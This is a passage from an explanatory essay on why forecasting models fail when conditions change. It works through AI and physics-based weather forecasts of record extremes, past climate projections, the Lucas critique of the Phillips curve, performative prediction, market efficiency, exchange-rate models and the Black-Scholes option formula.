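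Part of this pattern would appear even in a learned model with no trouble extrapolating. Developers typically train such models to minimise either the squared error, for which the best forecast is the average of the possible outcomes, or the absolute error, for which it is the median. Suppose the old record is 40°C, and tomorrow there is a 20% chance of 42°C and an 80% chance of 36°C. The average is 37.2°C and the median is 36°C. Each is the best forecast by its own measure, but will be about 5°C or 6°C too low on the days when the record is broken. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it sometimes forecasts 42°C.

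Scoring only record-breaking days also favours any model that forecasts records often, because its false alarms don't count. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues knew this and added tests that count false alarms, and HRES won those too. But Zhang then joined a second team to examine the scoring itself. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora on the records of 2022, at lead times of one to ten days. The table converts the paper's error rates into the number of records each model forecast for every 100 that occurred, with correct forecasts in brackets.

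| Model | Heat | Cold | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 152 (53) | 95 (51) | 99 (38) |
| GraphCast | 60 (30) | 48 (30) | 27 (9) |
| Aurora | 38 (27) | 45 (35) | 15 (10) |
| Pangu-Weather | 37 (18) | 10 (6) | 18 (4) |

HRES correctly forecast about twice as many heat records as Aurora, but it also raised 99 false alarms to Aurora's 11. A city that can open cooling centres at little cost would prefer HRES, while a power company that has to shut down a plant on every warning might prefer Aurora. The ranking also depends on the score used. HRES generally scores best when only days with records are counted, but the learned models do better at longer lead times under a score that penalises a false alarm up to three times as heavily as a comparable miss. After Biegert and colleagues corrected for each model's tendency to forecast records too often or too rarely, the models were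 about equally informative, though Pangu-Weather was somewhat less so. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), a similar earlier study, found GraphCast and FuXi the most informative in most settings.

Newer learned models produce ensembles, so evaluations no longer have to compare an average or a median with a single run. Wessel and colleagues tested two from Google DeepMind, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on the heat of 2022. Three days ahead, their Brier scores for record heat were 21% and 24% better. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every run of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 11% to 21% for GenCast and 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. These shares can't be compared with the 2% expected of a perfect ensemble over all days, because record days are the ones most likely to exceed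 every run. The Brier scores are better evidence because they count every day.

The size of the learned ensembles' advantage is subject to measurement uncertainty, because it depends on which data are taken as the true weather. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational estimate, which contained 795,818 record cases for 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 appeared in both. When scored against ERA5, the learned ensembles lost much of their lead, and for some hours of the day the physics-based ensemble did better on records. The learned ensembles again did better when scored against readings from 5,778 weather stations, but by a smaller margin of 7% to 10% three days ahead.

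Learned models now seem able to forecast some weather beyond their records, at least for heat. However, the evidence covers only one variable in one year, and the AIFS still underestimates the strength of tropical cyclones. *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) reports that Erich Fischer, a co-author of the study of 2018 and 2020, called that study's result a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. Running both kinds of model costs more, but it lets forecasters see which one is failing.

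### Projections and forecasts

Lorenz's limit applies to the weather on a particular day. We can still forecast that next July in Paris will be warmer than next January, because the difference depends on sunlight and hardly on today's weather. Climate is the statistics of weather over decades, and in the long run it depends on the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it sends back to space. Climate scientists call an outside change in this balance a forcing and measure it in watts per square metre. Forcings can come from carbon dioxide, methane, volcanic dust and changes in the sun.

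Modellers cannot calculate from physical laws how much carbon dioxide people will emit. Emissions depend on population, technology and policy, and governments may change their policy because of what the modellers publish. Modellers therefore assume a path for emissions and compute the warming that would follow. The result is a projection, a forecast conditional on the assumed path. To turn it into an ordinary forecast, someone also has to predict which path emissions will take.

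James Hansen and colleagues at NASA published three projections in 1988. Scenario A assumed fast growth in emissions, Scenario C assumed drastic cuts, and Scenario B lay between them. They called Scenario B "perhaps the most plausible of the three", but it overestimated the warming over the next three decades by about 54%. Part of this error came from the scenario's inputs. Its forcing grew 27% faster than the real forcing, chiefly because Hansen's team had expected more methane and halocarbons, a group of industrial gases that includes those governments agreed to restrict under the 1987 Montreal Protocol.

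### Seventeen old projections

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, separated the two kinds of error for 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. They first compared each projected rate of warming with the observed rate, from the year of publication to 2017 or the end of the projection. Then they compared the warming per unit of forcing, which they expressed as

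implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature) / (change in forcing)

Multiplying the ratio of warming to forcing by 3.7 watts per square metre, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, gives a temperature in degrees. Suppose a model projected 0.9°C of warming from 1.8 watts of extra forcing, but the world warmed by 0.6°C under 1.2 watts. Both ratios give 1.85°C, so the model got the climate's response right. The projection was 50% too warm because the modeller got the emissions wrong.

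Ten of the 17 projections matched the observed warming within the 95% uncertainty range. Four were too warm and three too cool. When Hausfather and colleagues accounted for the actual forcing, 14 of the 17 matched, including Hansen's Scenarios A and B.

J. M. Mitchell's 1970 projection matched the observed temperatures but failed once the forcing was taken into account. Like several other models of that decade, his assumed that the air warms as soon as the forcing rises. This left out the heat that the oceans slowly absorb and made the model too sensitive. He also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small, and the two mistakes cancelled. The projection was right for the wrong reason, a problem Saur worried about, but a simple count of matches would have included it among the successes.

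Matching observations is not always a demanding test. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 suggests that Hansen's model still warmed about 21% too much for each unit of forcing, but that error was within the uncertainty in the observations. The 17 projections are also not independent, since three came from Hansen's 1988 model. Finally, the correction for forcing assumes that temperature rises in proportion to forcing, which works poorly when forcing stops growing, as it did after 2000 in Scenario C.

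The projections also had to beat a baseline of no change in temperature. Both before and after the correction, they averaged 0.69 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than the baseline. No change was a fairer baseline in the early 1970s, when scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades, than it would be today, when anyone can beat it by extending the warming trend.

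The 14 of 17 figure is the right one for judging the physics, but an engineer planning a sea wall in 1988 could not know the next thirty years' emissions and had to rely on the uncorrected projections, with their record of 10 out of 17. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, pointed out that some of the old modellers assumed the air would hold 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2020. The true figure was below 415, and better physics would not have corrected that error.

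### Tuning and extrapolation

Climate models contain fitted parameters as well as physical laws. Clouds, for example, are much smaller than the cells of a global model, so modellers represent their combined effect with formulas and adjust, or "tune", the constants, much as aerodynamicists do for turbulence. Ahmadalipour argues in *The myth and reality of "physics-based" models in geosciences* that the label "physics-based" hides how much of the result depends on such constants. Different sets of constants can reproduce the same past, and errors can grow quickly when modellers apply a model to a climate unlike the one they tuned it to. A projection of 3°C of warming involves such a climate, because the thermometer record covers less than half that rise.

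Hausfather and colleagues concede that a climate model's agreement with past temperatures is not always independent of its tuning, so they scored only the years after each model's publication. Nobody could have tuned a model in 1975 to the warming of the 1990s. Their test therefore addresses the criticism that climate models succeed only by fitting past data, but it covers old, simple models that have long since been replaced. They left the newest projections they examined, from 2007, out of the main count because ten years was too short a period to judge them usefully.

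Modellers also reply that extrapolation is reasonable only because the models rest on physical law. Energy will still be conserved in a warmer world, but there is no particular reason to expect a purely statistical fit to twentieth-century data to hold there. Ben-Bouallègue therefore considers consistency with physical knowledge essential for climate projections, and even Ahmadalipour calls physics-based models indispensable for exploring conditions beyond the historical data. Some centres, including the UK's Met Office, also use the same atmospheric model for weather and climate, so they test its treatment of clouds and storms every day.

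Those daily tests cover fast processes in today's climate, so they provide little evidence about how quickly the deep ocean takes up heat or how clouds will respond to warming that nobody has observed. The record of past projections also covers only one quantity, the global average temperature, which is among the easiest to measure and project. Climate models disagree much more about future rainfall in particular regions, so a water authority planning a reservoir can't assume that rainfall projections are as reliable as those for global temperature.

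## The Phillips curve: how changing expectations broke a measured relation

Carbon dioxide traps heat in the same way whatever governments decide, so climate modellers can rely on that relation even though they cannot predict emissions. Economists who measure how people behave under one policy cannot be sure that people will behave the same way under the next.

In 1958 A. W. Phillips of the London School of Economics published a comparison of British unemployment and wage growth from 1861 to 1957. Wages rose quickly when unemployment was low and slowly, or not at all, when it was high. Phillips fitted his curve to the years before 1914, and the years after 1948 lay close to it, which was a strong out-of-sample test.

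In 1960 Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow sketched a similar curve for the United States, with price inflation in place of wage growth. They estimated that stable prices would come with unemployment of 5% to 6%, and that cutting unemployment to 3% might bring inflation of 4% to 5% a year. They warned that the curve could shift, but policymakers soon treated it as a set of combinations of unemployment and inflation to choose from. Economists built it into the large forecasting models of the 1960s and ran the models under different policies to predict the average unemployment and inflation that each policy would produce.

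In 1969 US unemployment averaged 3.5% and consumer prices rose by about 5.5%, close to the sketched curve. In 1975 unemployment was 8.5%. The same curve implied stable or falling prices at that rate, but inflation was about 9%.

The price of oil had roughly quadrupled in the meantime. An oil shock can raise inflation and unemployment together even if nobody's expectations change, so the 1975 figures alone can't show why the relation broke down. But in 1971, two years before the shock, unemployment was already 5.9% and inflation was above 4%. In the late 1960s, Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had argued that the trade-off would disappear once people came to expect inflation. According to *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013), Robert Lucas later restated their argument as one application of a more general principle.

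### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas imagined sellers in many separate markets. Each sees the price of her own goods before she learns what has happened to prices elsewhere. If her price is 5% higher than she expected, demand for her goods may have risen, which would be a reason to produce more, or all prices may have risen, which would not. Since she can't tell which has happened, she produces somewhat more. When all prices rise faster than expected, sellers everywhere make the same mistake, and output rises. Inflation that they expected doesn't raise output in this way.

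Lucas wrote this in terms of output, but it can be put in terms of unemployment:

u = u* − a × (π − πᵉ)

Here u is unemployment, π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, u* is the unemployment rate when they guess correctly, and a is a positive number.

Suppose u* is 6% and a is 0.5. For decades inflation has varied between 0% and 4% around an average of 2%, and people expect 2% every year. Putting πᵉ = 2 into the equation gives

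u = 6 − 0.5 × (π − 2) = 7 − 0.5π

An economist who fits a line to data from these decades will find exactly this relation, and it will look very stable. The government now asks what unemployment would be if it kept inflation at 6%. The fitted line gives 7 − 3 = 4%.

In the first year the forecast is right, because people still expect 2% inflation. If they expect 4% in the second year, unemployment is 5%. Once they expect 6%, unemployment is back at 6%, and the country has three times its old inflation with no more people in work. A government that wanted to keep unemployment at 4% would have to hold inflation 4 points above expectations every year. If people expect whatever inflation was last year, inflation would have to be 6%, then 10%, then 14%.

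The slope can change as well as the constant. In Lucas's model, the share of a surprise price rise that a seller attributes to her own market is

θ = (variance of relative prices) / (variance of relative prices + variance of the general price level)

If the two variances are 4 and 1, θ is 0.8, and she treats 4 percentage points of a 5% surprise as a real improvement in her own price. If erratic policy raises the second variance to 12, θ falls to 0.25, and she treats only 1.25 points as a real improvement. The same surprise then has less than a third of its former effect on output.

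Lucas had looked for this pattern in 1973, in data from eighteen countries. In the United States, where prices had been fairly stable, output rose clearly when total spending grew faster. In Argentina, where prices had been unstable, faster spending growth went almost entirely into higher prices. But most of the eighteen countries had similar records, so the result depended heavily on Argentina and Paraguay.

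### More data from the old policy

If the economist collected another hundred years of data under the old policy before giving her advice, she could estimate the constant of 7 more precisely and would be more confident in her forecast, but the forecast would still be wrong. She couldn't tell from the data that the 7 is really 6 + 0.5 × 2, where 2 is the inflation rate people expect, because an economy in which expectations don't matter and unemployment is always 7 − 0.5π would produce the same data. The two economies differ only when expected inflation moves away from 2%, which never happened in the period she is studying.

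Lucas showed that adding past inflation to the equation would not deal with expectations, although many economists thought it would. In the example above, past inflation would not improve the fit, because people expect 2% whatever inflation was last year.

If inflation tends to persist, past inflation does improve the fit, but the answer is still wrong. Suppose that half of any departure from 2% usually carries over into the next year, and people know this. They expect 1% plus half of last year's inflation, so the fitted equation becomes

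u = 6.5 − 0.5 × (this year's inflation) + 0.25 × (last year's inflation)

With inflation at 2% every year this gives 6% unemployment, and with inflation at 6% every year it gives 5%. The economist would report a smaller but permanent trade-off, but under a government that held inflation at 6%, people would stop expecting it to fall back towards 2%, and unemployment would return to 6%. By the time Lucas wrote, economists had tested Friedman and Phelps's claim by simulation in most of the major models, and the claim had failed in every one. These simulations all assumed that people would keep forming expectations in the old way.

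Forecasters could have found the mistake only with data collected under a different policy. Lucas noted that annual figures for 1929 to 1946 were readily available, but forecasters rarely checked their post-war equations against them.

He accepted that the models forecast well over short periods. Forecasters refitted their equations often, and if an equation had been overpredicting for several quarters, they lowered its constant by the average error. These corrections worked well in the short term because expectations usually change slowly. But a model that needs frequent correction to follow the economy for a few quarters can't show how a new policy would affect the economy over ten years. Good short-term forecasts were therefore no evidence that the policy simulations were sound, even though the same equations produced both.

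### Models built from preferences and constraints

Lucas wanted economists to model the decisions behind the measured relation. In the example, a modeller who knows that u* is 6 and a is 0.5 can replace an expectation of 2% with one of 6% and get the right answer, without having seen a year of high inflation. Most central banks developed dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models for this purpose. In these models, households choose how much to work and spend, given their preferences and budgets. Firms set prices given their costs, and both form expectations from the policy rule. To study a new rule, the modeller solves for all these decisions again.

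*DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) formalizes the argument. It shows that a model fitted to outcomes under one policy rule is biased under another. The modeller can correct this bias by solving the structural model again under the new rule, but not by gathering more data from the first. The proof assumes that the modeller has the right structure and that preferences and technology stay fixed when policy changes.

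Both assumptions are open to doubt. *The Lucas Critique Revisited* objects that individual demand depends on the state of the whole economy, so there is no reason to regard decisions by households and firms as more basic than the totals they add up to. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, takes up an argument by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that Lucas's remedy is vulnerable to his own critique. A modeller who simulates a change of rule usually assumes that people did not anticipate the change and then expect it to last forever. But if governments change their rules from time to time, sensible people will already have allowed for that.

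A structural model also has to forecast. Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak tested a standard DSGE model in *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?* (2010), using only data forecasters had at the time. Its forecasts of US inflation and growth were about as good as those of the Federal Reserve's staff and of a purely statistical model. But all three forecast very poorly, predicting little of the period's ups and downs.

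Edge and Gürkaynak pointed out that this is expected if the central bank is doing its job. A good thermostat corrects any predictable change in temperature, so the remaining changes are nearly random. Similarly, a central bank that offsets every foreseeable rise in inflation leaves only unforeseeable ones. A correct model would therefore forecast badly in such a period, as would many wrong ones. Edge and Gürkaynak concluded that forecast accuracy in calm years is a poor way to judge these models, which leaves open how to judge them.

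In November 2021 the Bank of England expected inflation to peak at about 5% the following spring, but it reached 11.1% in October 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised energy prices. No model of British households could have predicted the invasion. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's methods in *Forecasting for Monetary Policy Making and Communication at the Bank of England* (2024). He found that its forecasts had become much less accurate, but that other central banks and outside forecasters had done about as badly. He also found serious shortcomings in the Bank's main model, a DSGE model, which staff had to supplement with a good deal of judgement. He advised the Bank to publish alternative scenarios showing what it would do if its assumptions turned out wrong. Such scenarios are conditional, like climate projections, and readers can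 check the reasoning even if the assumed conditions never occur.

### How much the critique matters in practice

A policy change may alter behaviour so little that the old equation remains good enough. In 2003 Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer tested how stable different models of the US economy were when monetary policy changed. Some models with forward-looking expectations, which should have been immune to the critique, were less stable than simpler equations based on past data. A model can have the right kind of structure and still describe people's expectations badly.

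However, a test that finds no change may be too weak to detect one. In 2001 Jesper Lindé simulated an economy in which the critique applied by construction and had a large effect. A standard statistical test usually failed to detect this effect in samples as short as those economists have. Failing to find a break in real data is therefore only weak evidence that the critique is unimportant.

The size of the effect also depends on the policy. Lucas illustrated this with tax credits on business investment. Earlier researchers had estimated the effect of a US credit introduced in 1962 by assuming that firms believed it was permanent. If firms know that a credit is usually absent for about five years and then available for one, they will rush to buy equipment while it lasts. Lucas calculated that introducing such a credit would have about 4.5 times the effect of a permanent one. He assumed that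 firms could fully adjust their equipment within a year, and conceded that a more realistic delay would reduce the figure somewhat. Even an error half as large would make the estimate useless to a finance ministry.

Policymakers can make the public's reaction easier to forecast by announcing a rule and keeping to it. In Lucas's view, economists can't forecast the effects of a series of improvised decisions, because the public can't tell what rule, if any, policymakers are following.

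### A transformer in a simulated economy

The equations Lucas criticised were mostly linear and had few parameters. Modern machine-learning models are far more flexible, so they might learn enough about how an economy works to keep forecasting accurately after a policy change. In *Can a Transformer "Learn" Economic Relationships?*, Arpit Gupta and Alex Imas examined this possibility with a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. They trained it on data from a simulated economy that followed a New Keynesian model, a common kind of DSGE model, and then tested it on parameter settings absent from the training data.

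Over 50 simulated periods the transformer followed output, inflation and interest rates closely, though it slightly underestimated the largest swings. Gupta and Imas then applied single shocks, such as an unexpected change in interest rates, and compared the predicted effects with the true ones. The transformer usually got the initial direction right and the size roughly right, but its predictions oscillated too much and sometimes changed sign when the true response did not. A linear model fitted to past values, like the models of the 1970s, had a mean squared error about ten times as large as the transformer's in the forecasting test.

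The comparison was unfair because Gupta and Imas had given the transformer the new economy's parameters and shocks, which no real forecaster knows. They acknowledged this after readers commented. In a second experiment they gave the transformer only the outcomes, and it still did substantially better than a Kalman filter, a standard statistical method for tracking a changing system. This improves on the older methods, but the evidence covers only changes of policy within one simple economy whose basic structure stays the same. Gupta and Imas do not claim that the result would carry over to other kinds of economy or to a complete change of regime.

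Real data would make the task harder, because quarterly economic series rarely contain more than a few hundred observations. *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025) tries to overcome this shortage by training a transformer on real data mixed with millions of simulated histories from a DSGE model. The transformer learns much of its economics from the DSGE model, so it may also learn that model's mistakes.

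### When the public hears the forecast

Lucas considered how people react to policy, but they may also react to forecasts. The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that these reactions made economic forecasting impossible, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*.

In 1954 two papers showed that he had overstated his case. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* considered forecasts of prices, and a paper by Herbert Simon considered forecasts of elections, in which voters may join the expected winner or rally to the loser. Both showed that a forecaster can allow for people's reaction to a forecast and publish one that still comes true.

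Suppose the price of a crop, in pounds per tonne, depends on the price P that farmers expect when they plant:

price = 120 − 0.5 × P

If farmers expect a high price, they plant more, and the larger harvest lowers the price. Suppose the price is £120 minus half the price they expect. Without a forecast, they expect last year's price of £100, so the price will be £70. A forecaster who predicts £70 but doesn't publish it will be right. If she publishes £70, farmers plant less and the price is £85. If she publishes £80, the price is £80, and the forecast is correct even though every farmer has acted on it. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

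Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate Simon's general argument by plotting the outcome against the forecast in a square, with both running from 0 to 1. The outcome equals the forecast along one diagonal. Any unbroken curve from the left side of the square to the right must touch that diagonal somewhere, and wherever it does, the forecast comes true.

The argument fails if the curve can jump. Suppose that when the forecast is £80 or more, every farmer plants and the price falls to £50, and that when the forecast is below £80, none plants and the price rises to £110. Then no published forecast can be correct.

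Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that even if a correct forecast exists, the forecaster can't find it without knowing fully how people will react, including how many will believe her. If half the farmers ignore the forecast and go on expecting £100, the correct forecast is £76. A forecaster who thinks that everyone believes her will publish £80, and the price will be £75. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that when many markets interact under uncertainty, a statistically correct forecast may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

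When people react to a forecast, more than one forecast can sometimes come true. A trusted regulator's warning that a bank will fail can make it fail, but an announcement that the same bank is safe may also come true. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, warn that a self-fulfilling forecast produces no error for anyone to notice. For example, if a police department sends extra patrols wherever its software predicts crime, officers will record more crime there. Comparing the predictions with recorded crime will then make the software appear accurate, even if crime is no more common there than elsewhere.

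### Refitting after each reaction

Most forecasters don't try to work out the public's reaction in advance. They publish a forecast, see what happens and refit the model to the new data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) asked when this process converges. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so refitting would not change it.

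Their condition for reaching such a model is

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the strength of the public's reaction, measured by how far the data move when the model's parameters change. γ measures how sharply the model's loss, the penalty for its errors, curves around the best fit. β limits how quickly the slope of that loss can change when the data or the parameters change. Each refit multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks towards zero if that number is below 1.

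With a single forecast scored by squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε has to be below 1. For the farmers ε is 0.5. If the forecaster starts at £100 and each year publishes the previous year's price, her forecasts will be £100, £70, £85, £77.50 and £81.25, and their distance from £80 will halve each time. If the farmers react more strongly, so that the price is 176 − 1.2 × P, a forecast of £80 would still be correct, but a forecaster who starts at £90 will go on to publish £68, £94.40 and then £62.72. Her forecasts move further from £80 and her errors grow with every refit, even though she has more data each year.

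A model can be stable under refitting and still forecast poorly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the only stable model has the highest loss of all the available models when each is scored on the data it would produce. The forecaster can't discover this by refitting, because she sees only the reaction to the model she is using.

The model with the lowest loss can also be misleading, as this example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening if the published forecast is 50%, and each extra point in the forecast raises the chance by 0.2 points. A forecast of 75% makes the true chance 75%, so it is perfectly calibrated, and its expected Brier score is 0.1875. A forecast of 83.3% raises the chance only to 76.7%, so it is overconfident, but its expected score is better, at about 0.183, because the higher forecast makes the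 event slightly more certain and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning, and an ordinary accuracy score does not distinguish the two.

Perdomo and colleagues tested refitting on a credit-scoring problem with real financial histories, but they simulated the applicants' reactions with a formula. A real lender would have to estimate ε by changing its model and watching what applicants did. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same reaction. That assumption fails if applicants learn from experience, much as Lucas's sellers do when policy changes. Traders may remove a price pattern by trading on it, and a published forecast of AI progress may change how much companies invest in AI. In these fields too, the reaction measured after one forecast may differ from the reaction to the next.

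## Financial markets: how trading on a model changes what it predicts

If traders knew that a share costing £100 today would cost £105 tomorrow, they would buy it today until the price was close to £105. Most of the rise would then happen today, and anyone who checked the forecast tomorrow would see little further increase. Traders can respond to a price forecast within minutes, whereas farmers need a season.

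*An Equation and its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) recounts how a growing number of financial economists in the 1960s accepted a general form of this argument, called the efficient market hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, prices already reflect what people know, so only news moves them, and nobody can predict news.

Paul Samuelson, who had helped to sketch the American Phillips curve, proved a version of it in 1965 for futures, contracts that fix a price today for delivery later. The price of wheat itself may follow a predictable pattern, such as falling after each harvest. But if traders always set the futures price at the average of the outcomes they think possible, then

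today's futures price = expected value of tomorrow's futures price

Suppose that in March traders think wheat will cost either £180 or £220 in June, with equal chances, so the June contract costs £200. A crop report in May will settle the question. The contract will then rise or fall by £20, so the average change is zero. A trader who knew in March that a rise was more likely would buy, which would push the price above £200.

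Some predictable return can survive this process. Shares have to offer a higher average return than a savings account, or few people would accept the risk of holding them, and traders who know about the extra return have no reason to remove it. Trading and gathering information also cost money. In 1980 Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that if prices reflected all information, nobody could earn anything by gathering it, so nobody would. A pattern should therefore shrink until the remaining profit roughly covers the cost and risk of exploiting it.

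The results of professional investors mostly support the efficient-market hypothesis. In 1968 Michael Jensen reported that 115 US mutual funds had earned about 1.1% a year less, after expenses, than expected for their level of risk. One exception was Edward Thorp, a mathematician who had shown how to beat casinos at blackjack. He regularly earned far more than the riskless interest rate from hedged positions in shares and warrants, a kind of option. He told MacKenzie that the conventional wisdom about casinos had been wrong, so he saw no reason to believe people who said financial markets were efficient.

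### What happened to published patterns

Finance journals have reported many variables that seem to predict which shares will do well, such as a company's size or its share price over the past year. If such a pattern is a fluke, it should disappear as soon as the data in the original study end. If it is a reward for risk, it should continue after publication. If it comes from a mistake traders were making, the return should shrink once they have read about it.

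McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, separated these explanations by comparing the returns of 97 predictors from 80 studies in the original sample, between the sample's end and publication, and after publication. For most predictors, they bought the fifth of shares that it ranked highest and sold short the fifth that it ranked lowest. (To sell short is to sell borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back for less.) The average return was 0.582% a month in the original sample, 0.402% between its end and publication, and 0.264% after publication.

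Those averages imply declines of 31% and 55%. The better-known figures of 26% and 58% come from a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier record. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as an upper limit on the effect of flukes and other statistical biases, because some traders probably read the studies before publication. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to trading by people who had learned of the pattern. Trading in the relevant shares did increase after publication, and returns fell less for shares that were risky or hard to trade. An investor who relied on the average original study would have expected about 2.4 times the return he got, even before trading costs.

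The direction of the two declines is more certain than their exact size. McLean and Pontiff's 2013 draft, which covered 82 predictors, put them at about 10% and 35%. Patterns found by mechanically searching past data, with no journal article behind them, also later lost about half of their return. Some of the decline may therefore come from flukes, cheaper trading or traders' own research rather than from publication. Still, the average return on published patterns did not fall to zero, so most of these studies had probably found a real pattern.

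### Exchange rates with the right inputs

Several models available to currency forecasters in the 1970s computed an exchange rate from differences between two countries in money supply, income, interest rates, expected inflation and trade balances. The models matched the data used to fit them reasonably well. In *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) tested three of them out of sample on the dollar's exchange rates against the mark, the yen, the pound and a weighted average of currencies.

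Meese and Rogoff's data began in March 1973, when the major currencies started to float. They fitted each model to the data up to November 1976 and forecast the exchange rate one, three, six and twelve months ahead. They then added the next month's data, refitted the model and forecast again, repeating this until June 1981. The baseline was a random walk, which here means a forecast that the rate will not change. Forecasters normally have to predict a model's inputs too, but Meese and Rogoff supplied the actual values.

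Even with this help, none of the main versions had a smaller typical error than the no-change forecast at any horizon. In variants that used price levels instead of money supplies, the errors for the dollar-mark rate a year ahead were between 15% and 18%, compared with 13% for the no-change forecast. A few other variants did slightly better for one currency or horizon, but not consistently. The no-change forecast was also poor, with a typical error of 18% for the yen a year ahead.

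Hard-to-predict inputs alone can't explain why the exchange-rate models failed, because the test gave the models the actual values and they still failed. The fault lay in their equations, their parameters, or a change in the system. Wrong inputs can explain some of the errors in old climate projections, because more of those projections matched observations once Hausfather and colleagues supplied the actual forcing.

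Too little data could also have made the fitted parameters inaccurate, since the first forecasts used less than four years of monthly figures. In a companion study, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983), Meese and Rogoff took most of the parameters from theory and earlier research instead. The models' forecasts were still less accurate than assuming no change in the exchange rate at horizons under a year, though they were sometimes more accurate at longer ones. The failure could still have come from parameters that shifted after two oil shocks and several changes of policy, or from equations that were wrong. The usual equation for how much money people hold had already stopped working in several countries.

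Later results were mixed. In *Was It Real?* (1985), Meese and Rogoff found that the dollar models had done "somewhat less badly" in the Reagan years. In 2003 Yu-chin Chen and Rogoff found that world commodity prices help explain the currencies of Australia, New Zealand and Canada, which export a lot of commodities. Barbara Rossi surveyed the field in 2013 and concluded that whether exchange rates are predictable depends on the predictor, the horizon, the period, the model and the method of scoring. A forecaster who can choose all five after seeing the data has many chances to find a combination that appears to work.

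In 2005, Charles Engel and Kenneth West defended exchange-rate models by arguing that if a currency's value depends mainly on conditions people expect many years ahead, this year's money supply matters little and the rate will move almost like a random walk, even if the model is true. A model's failure to forecast better than an assumption of no change is then weak evidence against the theory. But a company that has to pay a bill in yen next year still has no reliably better forecast than today's rate.

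### The Black-Scholes model and the crash of 1987

A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike, on a later date. In the early 1970s Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton worked out how to price this option without forecasting whether the share would rise.

In a simplified example, a share costs £100 and in a month will cost either £120 or £90. An option to buy it at £100 will then be worth £20 if the share rises and nothing if it falls. A trader buys two-thirds of a share for £66.67, borrowing £60 of that interest-free. If the share rises, her holding is worth £80, and she has £20 after repaying the loan. If it falls, her holding is worth £60, and she has nothing after repaying the loan. The holding and loan together cost her £6.67 and pay the same as the option in both cases, so the option should also cost £6.67, whatever the probability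 of a rise. If the option sells for £8, she can sell it, set up the same holding and loan for £6.67, and keep £1.33 without risk.

Black, Scholes and Merton applied this reasoning to a price that moves all the time, with a trader who keeps adjusting the package. The price of the option is

C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T] / (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

Here S is the share price, K the strike, T the time left in years and r the riskless interest rate. N(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below x. σ is the share's volatility, the standard deviation of its returns over a year. With S and K both £100, three months left and no interest, the option costs £3.99 if volatility is 20% and £5.98 if it is 30%.

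The derivation requires percentage changes in the share price to follow a bell curve, with constant volatility and no sudden jumps. It also requires trading to be free, short selling to carry no penalty, and traders to be able to borrow without limit at the riskless rate. In 1973 these trading assumptions were far from true. Commissions were high, US rules prevented investors from buying shares entirely on credit, and anyone who lent shares to a short seller kept the proceeds of the sale as security.

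Early option prices fitted the Black-Scholes formula only roughly. Black and Scholes tested it on a New York broker's records and found systematic differences. When an options exchange opened in Chicago in 1973, the fit there was at first even worse. By the second half of the 1970s, the differences had become too small to matter economically.

MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory*, argue that the formula succeeded because its use changed the market, not because it had discovered an existing pattern. Black sold sheets of theoretical prices, which traders used to find options that were overpriced or underpriced by the formula. They sold the overpriced options and bought the underpriced ones, which moved both towards the theoretical price. The market also came to resemble the model's assumptions. For example, MacKenzie points out that the model helped to make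 one of them true, because regulators let the exchange's professional dealers borrow the whole cost of their hedges if their shareholdings stayed close to the amount the model prescribed.

Traders often run the formula backwards, putting in an option's market price and solving for σ, which is called the option's implied volatility. The model assumes a share has only one volatility, so all options on it with the same expiry date should have the same implied volatility, whatever their strike prices. By the late 1970s, option prices in Chicago came close to matching this prediction.

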